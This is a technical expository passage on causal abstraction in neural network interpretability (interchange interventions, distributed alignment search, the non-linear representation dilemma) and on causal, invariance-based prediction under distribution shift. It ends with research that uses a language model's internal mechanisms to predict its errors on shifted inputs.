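Swaps can also show that a description is too coarse. *Causal Abstraction* includes a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden neurons compute:

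- y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of y₁, y₂ and y₃. Geiger and colleagues simplify y₁ and y₂ to a single yes-or-no variable, "is x₁ at least as large as x₂?", and say that the network outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no. This description fails the swap test, although they present it as a valid abstraction. With base input (1, 5) and source input (5, 2), the swap changes the answer to yes, so the simple model outputs 1. The network takes y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 0 from the source and y₃ = 6 from the base, so it outputs 4.5. A different description passes the test: y₁ and y₂ together store the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and the network adds this to x₁ + x₂ and halves the result.

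### Distributed alignment search

These examples assume that each quantity has its own neurons, but networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, each of which also helps to store other quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0:

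- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which means "true" if positive

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ stores p. Take (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source input. Under the simple model, swapping in the source's p should make the output true. But swapping in the source's h₁ (0.60) and keeping the base's h₂ (0.94) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. Neither neuron stores p alone, because the activations are p and q rotated by 20°. The projection of (h₁, h₂) onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly p.

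Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the swap is:

r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The vectors r_base and r_source are the site's activations on the base and source inputs. The rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The result takes the hypothesised variable from the source and everything else from the base.

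In the example, Q has the single row (0.94, 0.34). The source's activations are (0.60, 1.28), and their part along Q is (0.94, 0.34). The base's activations are (−0.34, 0.94), which have no part along Q, so they are kept unchanged. Adding the source's part along Q to them gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which means true, as the hypothesis predicted.

In a real network nobody knows Q in advance, so researchers learn it from examples:

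1. Choose a simple model, a site in the network and the number of directions for each variable.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, calculate the simple model's output after the swap and use it as the correct label.
3. Start with a random Q, make the same swaps in the network, and record the probability that it gives to each label.
4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the average of −log(probability of the label). The network's own weights stay fixed.
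5. Calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

An IIA of 100% means that the abstraction held for every pair tested. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would give about 50%.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task with four objects, (w = x) = (y = z), where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found directions for both results in the network's first layer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. When the researchers matched the results to whole neurons, a brute-force search reached only 60%, and the whole-neuron match closest to the DAS solution reached 73%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity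 of w and does everything else in the last step, stayed near 50%. This algorithm also produces the right outputs, so the network's behaviour alone couldn't have ruled it out.

A perfect score still doesn't guarantee the right level of description. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" for "car". A variable for the relation between the two words had an IIA of 100%, but the researchers could split its directions almost perfectly into one set that stored the first word and another that stored the second. BERT apparently hadn't computed the relation at that point and was only passing the two words forward. The same kind of split failed on the network that compared pairs, so that network seems to compute whether w equals x as an intermediate result.

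### Patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Geiger and colleagues argue that other popular methods fit the same framework. Activation patching is another name for an interchange intervention, although some researchers use the term more loosely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one early component with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The classifier's answer changed to vacuum cleaner. This shows that the component carries information that decides the answer, but it does not show what that information is.

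In circuit analysis, researchers look for a small part of the network that can still produce a behaviour when they disable or scramble the rest. In terms of causal abstraction, this tests which variables the simple model can ignore. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Each feature is a candidate variable. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a lossless change of coordinates, like the 20° rotation. In practice, a sparse autoencoder only approximately reconstructs the original activations, so it may miss some of the mechanism.

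### Almost any algorithm can fit

DAS considers only perpendicular directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Geiger and colleagues deliberately left the choice open, because networks may store some quantities in more complicated ways. A variant of the adding network shows the danger. Suppose one layer holds three numbers: a, b + c, and a copy of b that later layers ignore. The next layer adds the first two. This network plainly combines b with c, but someone could describe the same layer using three different numbers:

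- a + b, which is the first number plus the third
- c, which is the second minus the third
- b, which is the third

The translation loses no information, so it works in both directions. If we run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) and replace a + b with its value from the source input (4, 5, 7), the new description becomes 9, 3 and 2. Translating this back gives layer values of 9 − 2 = 7, 3 + 2 = 5 and 2, and the network outputs 7 + 5 = 12. The hypothesis that the network stores a + b passes, and it would pass for every other pair of inputs. But the translation has used the ignored copy of b to do arithmetic that the network never does. DAS would reject the hypothesis, because no set of perpendicular directions gives the right output for every pair.

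Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If researchers allow any reversible translation, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
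- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are enough. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, the translation itself can recover the input and run the algorithm. If every output is reachable, the translation can then choose activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

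Sutter and colleagues then trained neural networks to act as translations. In a task comparing two pairs, a translation limited to perpendicular directions scored high in early layers and much lower in the third, broadly as in the original DAS experiments. Flexible translations scored almost perfectly in every layer, so researchers could no longer use the scores to tell where in the network the computation happened.

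Another experiment used indirect object identification, in which a language model reads text such as "Ann and Bob met for lunch, and Bob gave the bill to" and should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks one accordingly. With a flexible translation, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task at all.

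Even the flexible translations didn't fit everything. On the task of comparing pairs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% for the algorithm that remembers only the first object, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a translation network that was too small. IIA was also low for indirect object identification when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs.

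### Many explanations of one small network

The problem can also arise without flexible translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to examine every group of neurons, without rotations.

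The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including matches for both algorithms. Starting instead from the network's parts, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and they could read each circuit as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average.

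Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can store the same value twice. Language models also have to do far more with their neurons than a network that only computes XOR. Still, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

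The gearbox was an easier case because anyone who opened it could see whether it had three gears or five. A neural network isn't divided into obvious parts, and if researchers can divide it however they like, looking inside may not settle which explanation is right.

### Restricting the translation

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But those formulations agree in every situation. Two explanations of a neural network might agree on every swap that researchers have tried and still disagree about new inputs, which are often the reason for wanting a mechanism in the first place. (Some researchers also doubt that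 an explanation has to be causal to predict well.)

A second reply is to restrict the translation, usually to rotations. The best evidence for this restriction comes from Sutter and colleagues' own experiments with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The version with 410 million parameters started to learn indirect object identification around training step 3,000. The most flexible translation scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as it should if it measures something the model has learned.

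Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify it. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even this restricted translation may have learned some of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities in a form that a rotation can isolate. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

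Two checks make a high score more convincing. The first repeats the search on a network with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues did this, DAS scored at chance on small networks, but its score rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a high IIA is weaker evidence in a wide layer. The second check tests the translation on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names.

Preferring simpler explanations was not enough to single out one circuit in the XOR experiments, because more than one had the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest enforcing more of the original theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

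### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without having to choose one explanation of how they work. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. They check whether the activations of network 1 are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of network 2, and repeat the comparison starting from network 2. Activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if a network's own variant is closer only half the time, which means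 the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva built networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two counted to detect duplicates. Networks with the same design had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting designs, but 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On indirect object identification, it was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier circuit analyses, which found that the two families do the task differently.

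If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small language model and apply what they learn to a larger one that has high congruity with it. But the method doesn't fully solve the earlier problems. Before making variants of a network, researchers have to know which of its parts are irrelevant. This requires a circuit, and there may be many. The measure of similarity also relies on linear transformations, so it could miss similarities that only a more complicated transformation would reveal.

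### Finding the simple model automatically

DAS can find where a network stores a variable, but a person still has to propose the variable. Méloux and colleagues say that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. Huang and colleagues, who use these tools to predict when language models will make mistakes, took their simple models from earlier publications.

Researchers have automated some of the related work. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of DAS that also learns how many directions each variable needs, a number the researcher has to choose in the original method. Zhang describes its use on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to find yes-or-no variables in a simple numerical reasoning task. Other projects have used language models to describe individual neurons, or have trained a second network to find where the first one stores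 a given concept. These methods label or locate parts of a mechanism but don't show how the parts fit together.

Sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery start from the network, so researchers don't have to guess the algorithm first. But people usually have to work out what the parts found by these methods do, and Cirillo and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

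For very small problems, a computer can list every algorithm. Méloux and colleagues did this for XOR and found 56 formulas with up to three levels of logic gates. The number of possibilities grows too quickly for this to work on a language model. Even an exhaustive search may leave no clear way to choose among the candidates, since several algorithms can match the same network perfectly.

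## When should a causal model predict better than a statistical one?

The main reason to expect the extra work of a mechanistic model to improve predictions is that some relations in the data hold when conditions change and others don't. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to formalise this idea.

### The invariance argument

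In a structural causal model, the quantity to be predicted, Y, is given by one equation, Y := f(direct causes of Y, noise). Interventions on other variables do not change this equation, so for given values of Y's direct causes, the distribution of Y is the same before and after the intervention. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that this may not hold for given values of indirect causes, or if some direct causes are left out.

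Predictions of Y based on its effects have no such protection. The number of people carrying umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but only while people carry them because of the weather. If a company gives away thousands of umbrellas as advertising, the count goes up without any increase in rain.

### A worked example

Suppose X has a variance of 1, and:

- Y := X + noise
- Z := sY + noise

The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. X causes Y, and Y causes Z with strength s. The training data come from a period when s = 1.

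One predictor uses X alone. This is the causal predictor, because its only input is a cause of Y. The other is (X + Z)/2, which ordinary least squares gives at s = 1, where X and Z are equally noisy measurements of Y. The causal predictor misses only Y's noise, so its average squared error is 1 whatever happens to s. The error of the other predictor is:

Y − (X + Z)/2 = ½(1 − s) × X + ½(2 − s) × (noise in Y) − ½ × (noise in Z)

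Squaring and averaging gives [(1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1] / 4.

| s | X alone | (X + Z)/2 | Best predictor if s is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The statistical predictor has half the error of the causal one under training conditions. It remains more accurate under moderate changes, but the causal predictor has lower error when s is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62.

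The last column shows that someone with the whole causal model can do better than either predictor. They can work out the new s without measuring Y, because it equals the covariance of X and Z. For a known s, the best prediction is (X + sZ)/(1 + s²), with an error of 1/(1 + s²). At s = −1, Z is as informative as it was in training, but with the opposite sign. Using only the causes is safe when nobody knows what has changed, but it gives up much of the benefit of a mechanistic model.

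Suppose instead that the change affects Y's own mechanism, so that Y := noise while s stays at 1. The causal predictor's error rises to 2, while the error of (X + Z)/2 is only 0.75. The causal predictor is now worse than predicting zero every time, which would give an error of 1. The unused switch on the gearbox causes this kind of change. The crank no longer helps predict the wheel, but a dial driven by the wheel still does. The covariance of X and Z is also zero here, as it is when s = 0, so someone updating the causal model could attribute the change to the wrong line unless they noticed that Z's variance is 2 instead of 1.

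### The lowest worst-case error

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) turn the invariance argument into a theorem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. The theorem applies to any set of inputs whose relation to Y stays the same, such as the direct causes of Y. The predictor based on those inputs is minimax, meaning it has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor over all the distributions that preserve the relation.

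In the worked example, Z is pure noise at s = 0, so no predictor can have an error below 1 there. The error from using X alone never exceeds 1, so if s = 0 is possible, no predictor has a lower worst-case error. A predictor that gives any weight to Z can do far worse. If someone sets Z to a constant c, the error of (X + Z)/2 is 1.25 + c²/4, which is 26.25 when c = 10 and grows without limit as c grows.

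The theorem assumes that the relation between the chosen inputs and Y also holds in the new conditions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test this assumption on the training data, and they doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without one like it.

The guarantee is also less valuable when shifts are small. If s is sure to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the error of (X + Z)/2 never exceeds 0.875, while the error of X alone is 1, so using Z is better even in the worst case. If s averages 1 across new conditions, the average error of (X + Z)/2 is 0.5 plus half the variance of s, so X alone does better on average only if that variance is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for least squares on pooled data. The invariant predictor is at least as good on average if the effect's strength averages zero, but otherwise the strength may have to vary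 widely between conditions for it to do better.

Hidden causes create another difficulty. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, describe a system with a hidden factor U, which equals 1 in 95% of cases:

- X is 1 when exactly one of U and V is 1, where V is a second hidden factor.
- Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, except that noise reverses the result 5% of the time.

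In the original conditions, V is 1 in 20% of cases, so X = 1 almost always means that U = 1, and Y is 1 in only about 6% of the cases where X = 1. In the new conditions, V is 1 in 90% of cases, X = 1 is much weaker evidence about U, and Y is 1 in about 34% of the cases where X = 1, as *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports. Y's mechanism is the same in both conditions, but a predictor given only X also relies on the relationship between X and U, which has changed.

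Even when every cause is visible, the training data may not cover the values those causes take in new conditions. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that a predictor that relies only on causal factors and fits its training conditions perfectly is also optimal in new ones, provided the values of those factors stay within the range seen in training. As with the motor-driven gearbox, knowing that a relation stays the same doesn't tell us what it is at values nobody has measured.

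### Invariant causal prediction

The argument also works in reverse. If the relation between Y and its causes stays the same across conditions, researchers can look for causes by checking which relations stay the same. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced, needs data from several environments, meaning sets of conditions such as different hospitals or experiments:

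1. Take every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, and use it to predict Y.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if they differ.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

Suppose that X has variance 1 and s = 1 in environment 1 of the worked example, and that X has variance 4 and s = 0 in environment 2.

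| Inputs | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 5 | rejected |
| X | coefficient 1, error 1 | coefficient 1, error 1 | survives |
| Z | coefficient 0.67 | coefficient 0 | rejected |
| X and Z | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | coefficients 1 and 0 | rejected |

The method correctly reports X. If the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that the answer contains no false causes. The true set of causes survives at least 95% of the time, and when it does, the answer can't include a variable outside it, because the answer contains only variables that are in every surviving subset. Researchers don't have to know which variables the environments changed, as long as nothing intervened on Y itself.

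But the method often returns too few variables. If only s differed between the environments, Y would have variance 2 in both, the empty subset would survive, and the method would report no causes. With a single environment, it never reports any, apart from testing errors. That caution makes sense when looking for causes, but it is bad for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose the surviving subset that predicts best on held-out data, even if it includes effects of Y. Both methods become slow with many variables, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets.

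### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, because no pixel causes a picture to be labelled "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learned to tell cows from camels mainly by whether the background is green or beige, so it fails on cows photographed on a beach. If the link between cows and grass is stronger in some training environments than in others, that variation suggests the network should ignore the background.

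Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network Φ to turn each input into a representation, together with a final predictor w that reads the representation. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible predictor from Φ in every training environment

If Φ kept the background, the best w would differ between environments and the condition would fail. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

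minimise Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope isn't zero and the penalty applies. A larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse a simplified version of an image task in which colour is a misleading clue. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% in the test. Ordinary training relies on colour and gets 90% of the test cases wrong. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) relies on shape and gets 25% wrong. The version of IRM with a penalty also finds this solution when the penalty's weight, λ, is very large.

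But with slightly different numbers, the penalty makes the test loss worse. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. The exact version of IRM has a test loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and the penalised version 0.38. The penalty only detects whether rescaling all the predictions would help, and a predictor can pass that check while relying heavily on colour. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

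Even the exact version can fail if there are too few environments. Suppose the training environments in the worked example are s = 1 and s = 0. The best scaling factor for (X + Z)/2 is exactly 1 in both, so the penalty is zero. If X and the noises follow bell curves, this predictor also meets the exact condition. Its errors (0.5 and 1.5) have the same total as the causal predictor's (1 and 1), so IRM's objective does not favor X. A third environment with s = −1 would reveal the problem, because the best scaling factor there is −1. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires at least three environments in a case like this one, and more when there are more inputs.

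Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how demanding this requirement is. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features, meaning features whose relation to the label varies. With fewer environments, it relies on some of those features. An image has many such features, and a dataset may have only a few environments. In the non-linear case, they construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised objective and almost matches the right one on the training data. Far from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way. These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so small samples don't cause the failures.

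*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives this shortage of environments as one reason why such methods haven't consistently beaten ordinary training in experiments. The methods' guarantees depend on varied training environments, and with only a few environments, researchers can't tell whether they vary enough. The paper adds that pushing a network towards invariance can make it discard information it needs.

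### Anchor regression

Anchor regression gives up protection against unlimited shifts in return for smaller errors under ordinary conditions. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate it with a system in which H is hidden and A, the "anchor", records which of two batches each observation came from (+1 or −1):

- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

The direct effect of X on Y has a slope of 1. Least squares gives about 1.67, because a high X also suggests a high H. For any slope b, anchor regression splits the error Y − bX into the part that A predicts, which here is the average error in each batch, and the remainder. It then chooses b to minimise:

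average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

When γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method penalises differences in error between batches more heavily. In this system the slope approaches the causal value of 1, because A affects Y only through X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, the quantity the method minimises equals the worst squared error over all shifts of the kind A produced, up to √γ times as strong. With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts in X of up to about 2.24.

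The equations imply these squared errors when every observation of X is shifted by the same amount:

| Method | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal slope | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Least squares predicts best when there is no shift, anchor regression predicts best at a shift of 1.8, and the causal slope predicts best only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

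The causal slope predicts worse than least squares if the hidden variable H shifts instead, whatever the size of the shift. Moving H by t gives the causal slope an error of 5 + 4t², compared with about 3.22 + 1.78t² for least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same pattern in a similar system. Anchor regression can guard against shifts in hidden variables, or in Y itself, but only if the anchor produced shifts in the same direction during training. The user also has to choose γ, which means guessing how large future shifts will be.

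### Bounding the error in a new domain

Sometimes researchers know part of the causal structure, including which mechanisms might differ in a new domain, but not how they will differ. They can record this in a selection diagram, a causal graph with marks on the mechanisms that may change. Jalaldoust and colleagues use such diagrams to calculate the largest error a given predictor could have in the new domain.

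In one example, Y depends on whether an odd number of ten binary causes are present, but a hidden disturbance reverses Y 20% of the time. A variable W records almost perfectly whether the disturbance occurred. Z copies Y 90% of the time and W the other 10%. In the new domain, the causes have different frequencies and W becomes a coin toss, while the mechanisms of Y and Z stay the same.

| Inputs | Error in two training domains | Error in new domain | Largest possible error |
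|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Ten causes | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% and 5% | 4% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the causes and W can change in any way. Z can be wrong only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time, so even in the worst case the predictor based on Z is safer than the causal one. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which covers a wider set of changes, including changes to Z's mechanism. Someone who knows that Z's mechanism is stable can rule out changes to it.

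*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which one such stable set of inputs, called the stable blanket, has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor. In one example, selecting a predictor by its training error gives a worst-case error of 3/4 instead of 2/3. But *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case in which using every stable relation gives a larger error than always predicting the average of Y.

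In most systems, a predictor's worst-case error is too complicated to bound by hand, so Jalaldoust and colleagues compute it. When X and Y are binary, the hidden influences on Y can only make it follow one of four rules: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Each rule can occur with either value of X, which gives eight probabilities. If a training domain and the new domain share a mechanism, the corresponding probabilities must match. A computer then searches for the probabilities that fit the training data and make the predictor's error as large as possible. For larger systems, the researchers use neural networks as the candidate causal models and search by gradient ascent. If that search stops short of the true maximum, the bound will be too low.

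Bounds can also help when a little data from the new domain is available. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* uses them to exclude relations between X and Y that are inconsistent with the diagram and the training domains, before fitting a predictor to the new data. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) apply similar methods to choosing actions in a new domain. The algorithm in the 2026 paper uses each source domain to calculate a range for an action's average reward, then keeps the overlap. For example, ranges of 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.9 overlap from 0.4 to 0.7. An action isn't worth trying if its highest possible average reward is below another action's lowest.

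All these bounds depend on the diagram being right. If Z's mechanism could also change in Jalaldoust and colleagues' example, the largest possible error of the predictor based on Z would be 100% instead of 10%.

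## Can a language model's internal mechanisms predict when it will be wrong?

For most systems, nobody can check a causal diagram directly. Diagrams of language models are easier to check, because researchers can use distributed alignment search to locate some of a model's internal causal variables by experiment. Huang and colleagues used variables found this way to predict when a model's answers would be wrong.

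They reasoned that a model that usually gets a type of question right probably has a systematic way of doing so. If an unfamiliar format stops that procedure from working, the model will still produce an answer in some other way, but that answer is more likely to be wrong. They first find the mechanism using familiar questions that the model answers correctly, then check whether the same mechanism produced the model's answer to a new question. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer.

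### Checking a price range

In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the language model judges whether an item's price falls within a range, with prompts such as "Does the following item cost between $4 and $9? Item: $6.50." The simple causal model has two internal variables. P is true if the price is above the lower bound, Q if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, they located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the price.

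Now suppose someone asks the same question in pounds and the model answers "yes". Counterfactual simulation, the more successful of the two methods that Huang and colleagues propose, tests this answer with interchange interventions:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the parts of its internal state that should hold P and Q.
2. Take a familiar question whose answer is "no" only because the item is too cheap, such as an $8 item and a range of $10 to $15. Here P is false and Q is true.
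3. Replace this question's P with the P from the new question. If the new P is true, the answer should change to "yes".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions. Then test Q in the same way, using questions in which the item is too expensive.
5. Calculate the share of swaps that give the expected answer. A low share predicts that the model's answer to the new question is wrong.

If the model had answered "no" to the question in pounds, at least one of the two variables should have been false, so swaps showing that both were true would suggest a mistake. The real mechanism also seems to contain a shortcut, in which the model answers "no" without using Q when the price is below the lower bound.

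For a single internal variable V, the method estimates how probable the model's answer Y is given V alone:

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) × P(B | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

B is the background, meaning everything in the model's state at that location except V. V comes from the new question and B from randomly chosen familiar ones, so the two are independent and the sum is an average over backgrounds. For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each of two new questions. Moving V from the first question into four familiar ones gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9, which average 0.9. Moving V from the second gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The model was equally confident in both answers, but the second depended mostly on something other than V.

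The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to tell the values of V apart, such as "above the lower bound" and "below the lower bound", using only the part of the model's state that stores V. For a new question, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score of 0.55 means that the state is close to the boundary between the two values, so the model may not clearly represent either one. One weakness is that a very unusual state can still get a high score, because the score rises with distance from the boundary.

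### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on five tasks:

- judging whether a price is within a range
- indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person mentioned only once
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- pretending not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from

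They made two shifted versions of each task, for example by adding typos or using a different currency sign. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

They measured performance with AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The main baselines were the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own output) and an ordinary probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's state at the last token of the prompt.

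The table shows one shifted version of each task. Confidence and counterfactual simulation have several variants, and the figures are for the best variant in each row.

| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name identification, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
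| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Extra misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, but it did worse after each of these shifts. The same thing happened in the simple equations, where a predictor that used an effect of Y did best until the strength of that effect changed. Across the ten shifted settings, counterfactual simulation came first in eight and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

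The ordinary probe did worst on name identification. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the researchers replaced American names with Chinese ones, and to 0.44 when they rephrased the question, which means it scored wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A probe trained on the causal variable did better, but its AUC still fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with Chinese names and 0.67 with the rephrased question. Much of the advantage of counterfactual simulation therefore seems to come from testing whether the variable produces the answer, as well as from knowing where the variable is.

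Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by taking both worked examples in the city task's prompt from the same country. With two Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With two cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy dropped to 72% and the AUC of confidence to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. One plausible error here is that the model copies "Suriname" from the examples. Counterfactual simulation would detect this, because moving the state for a city such as Lyon into an ordinary prompt would produce "France" instead.

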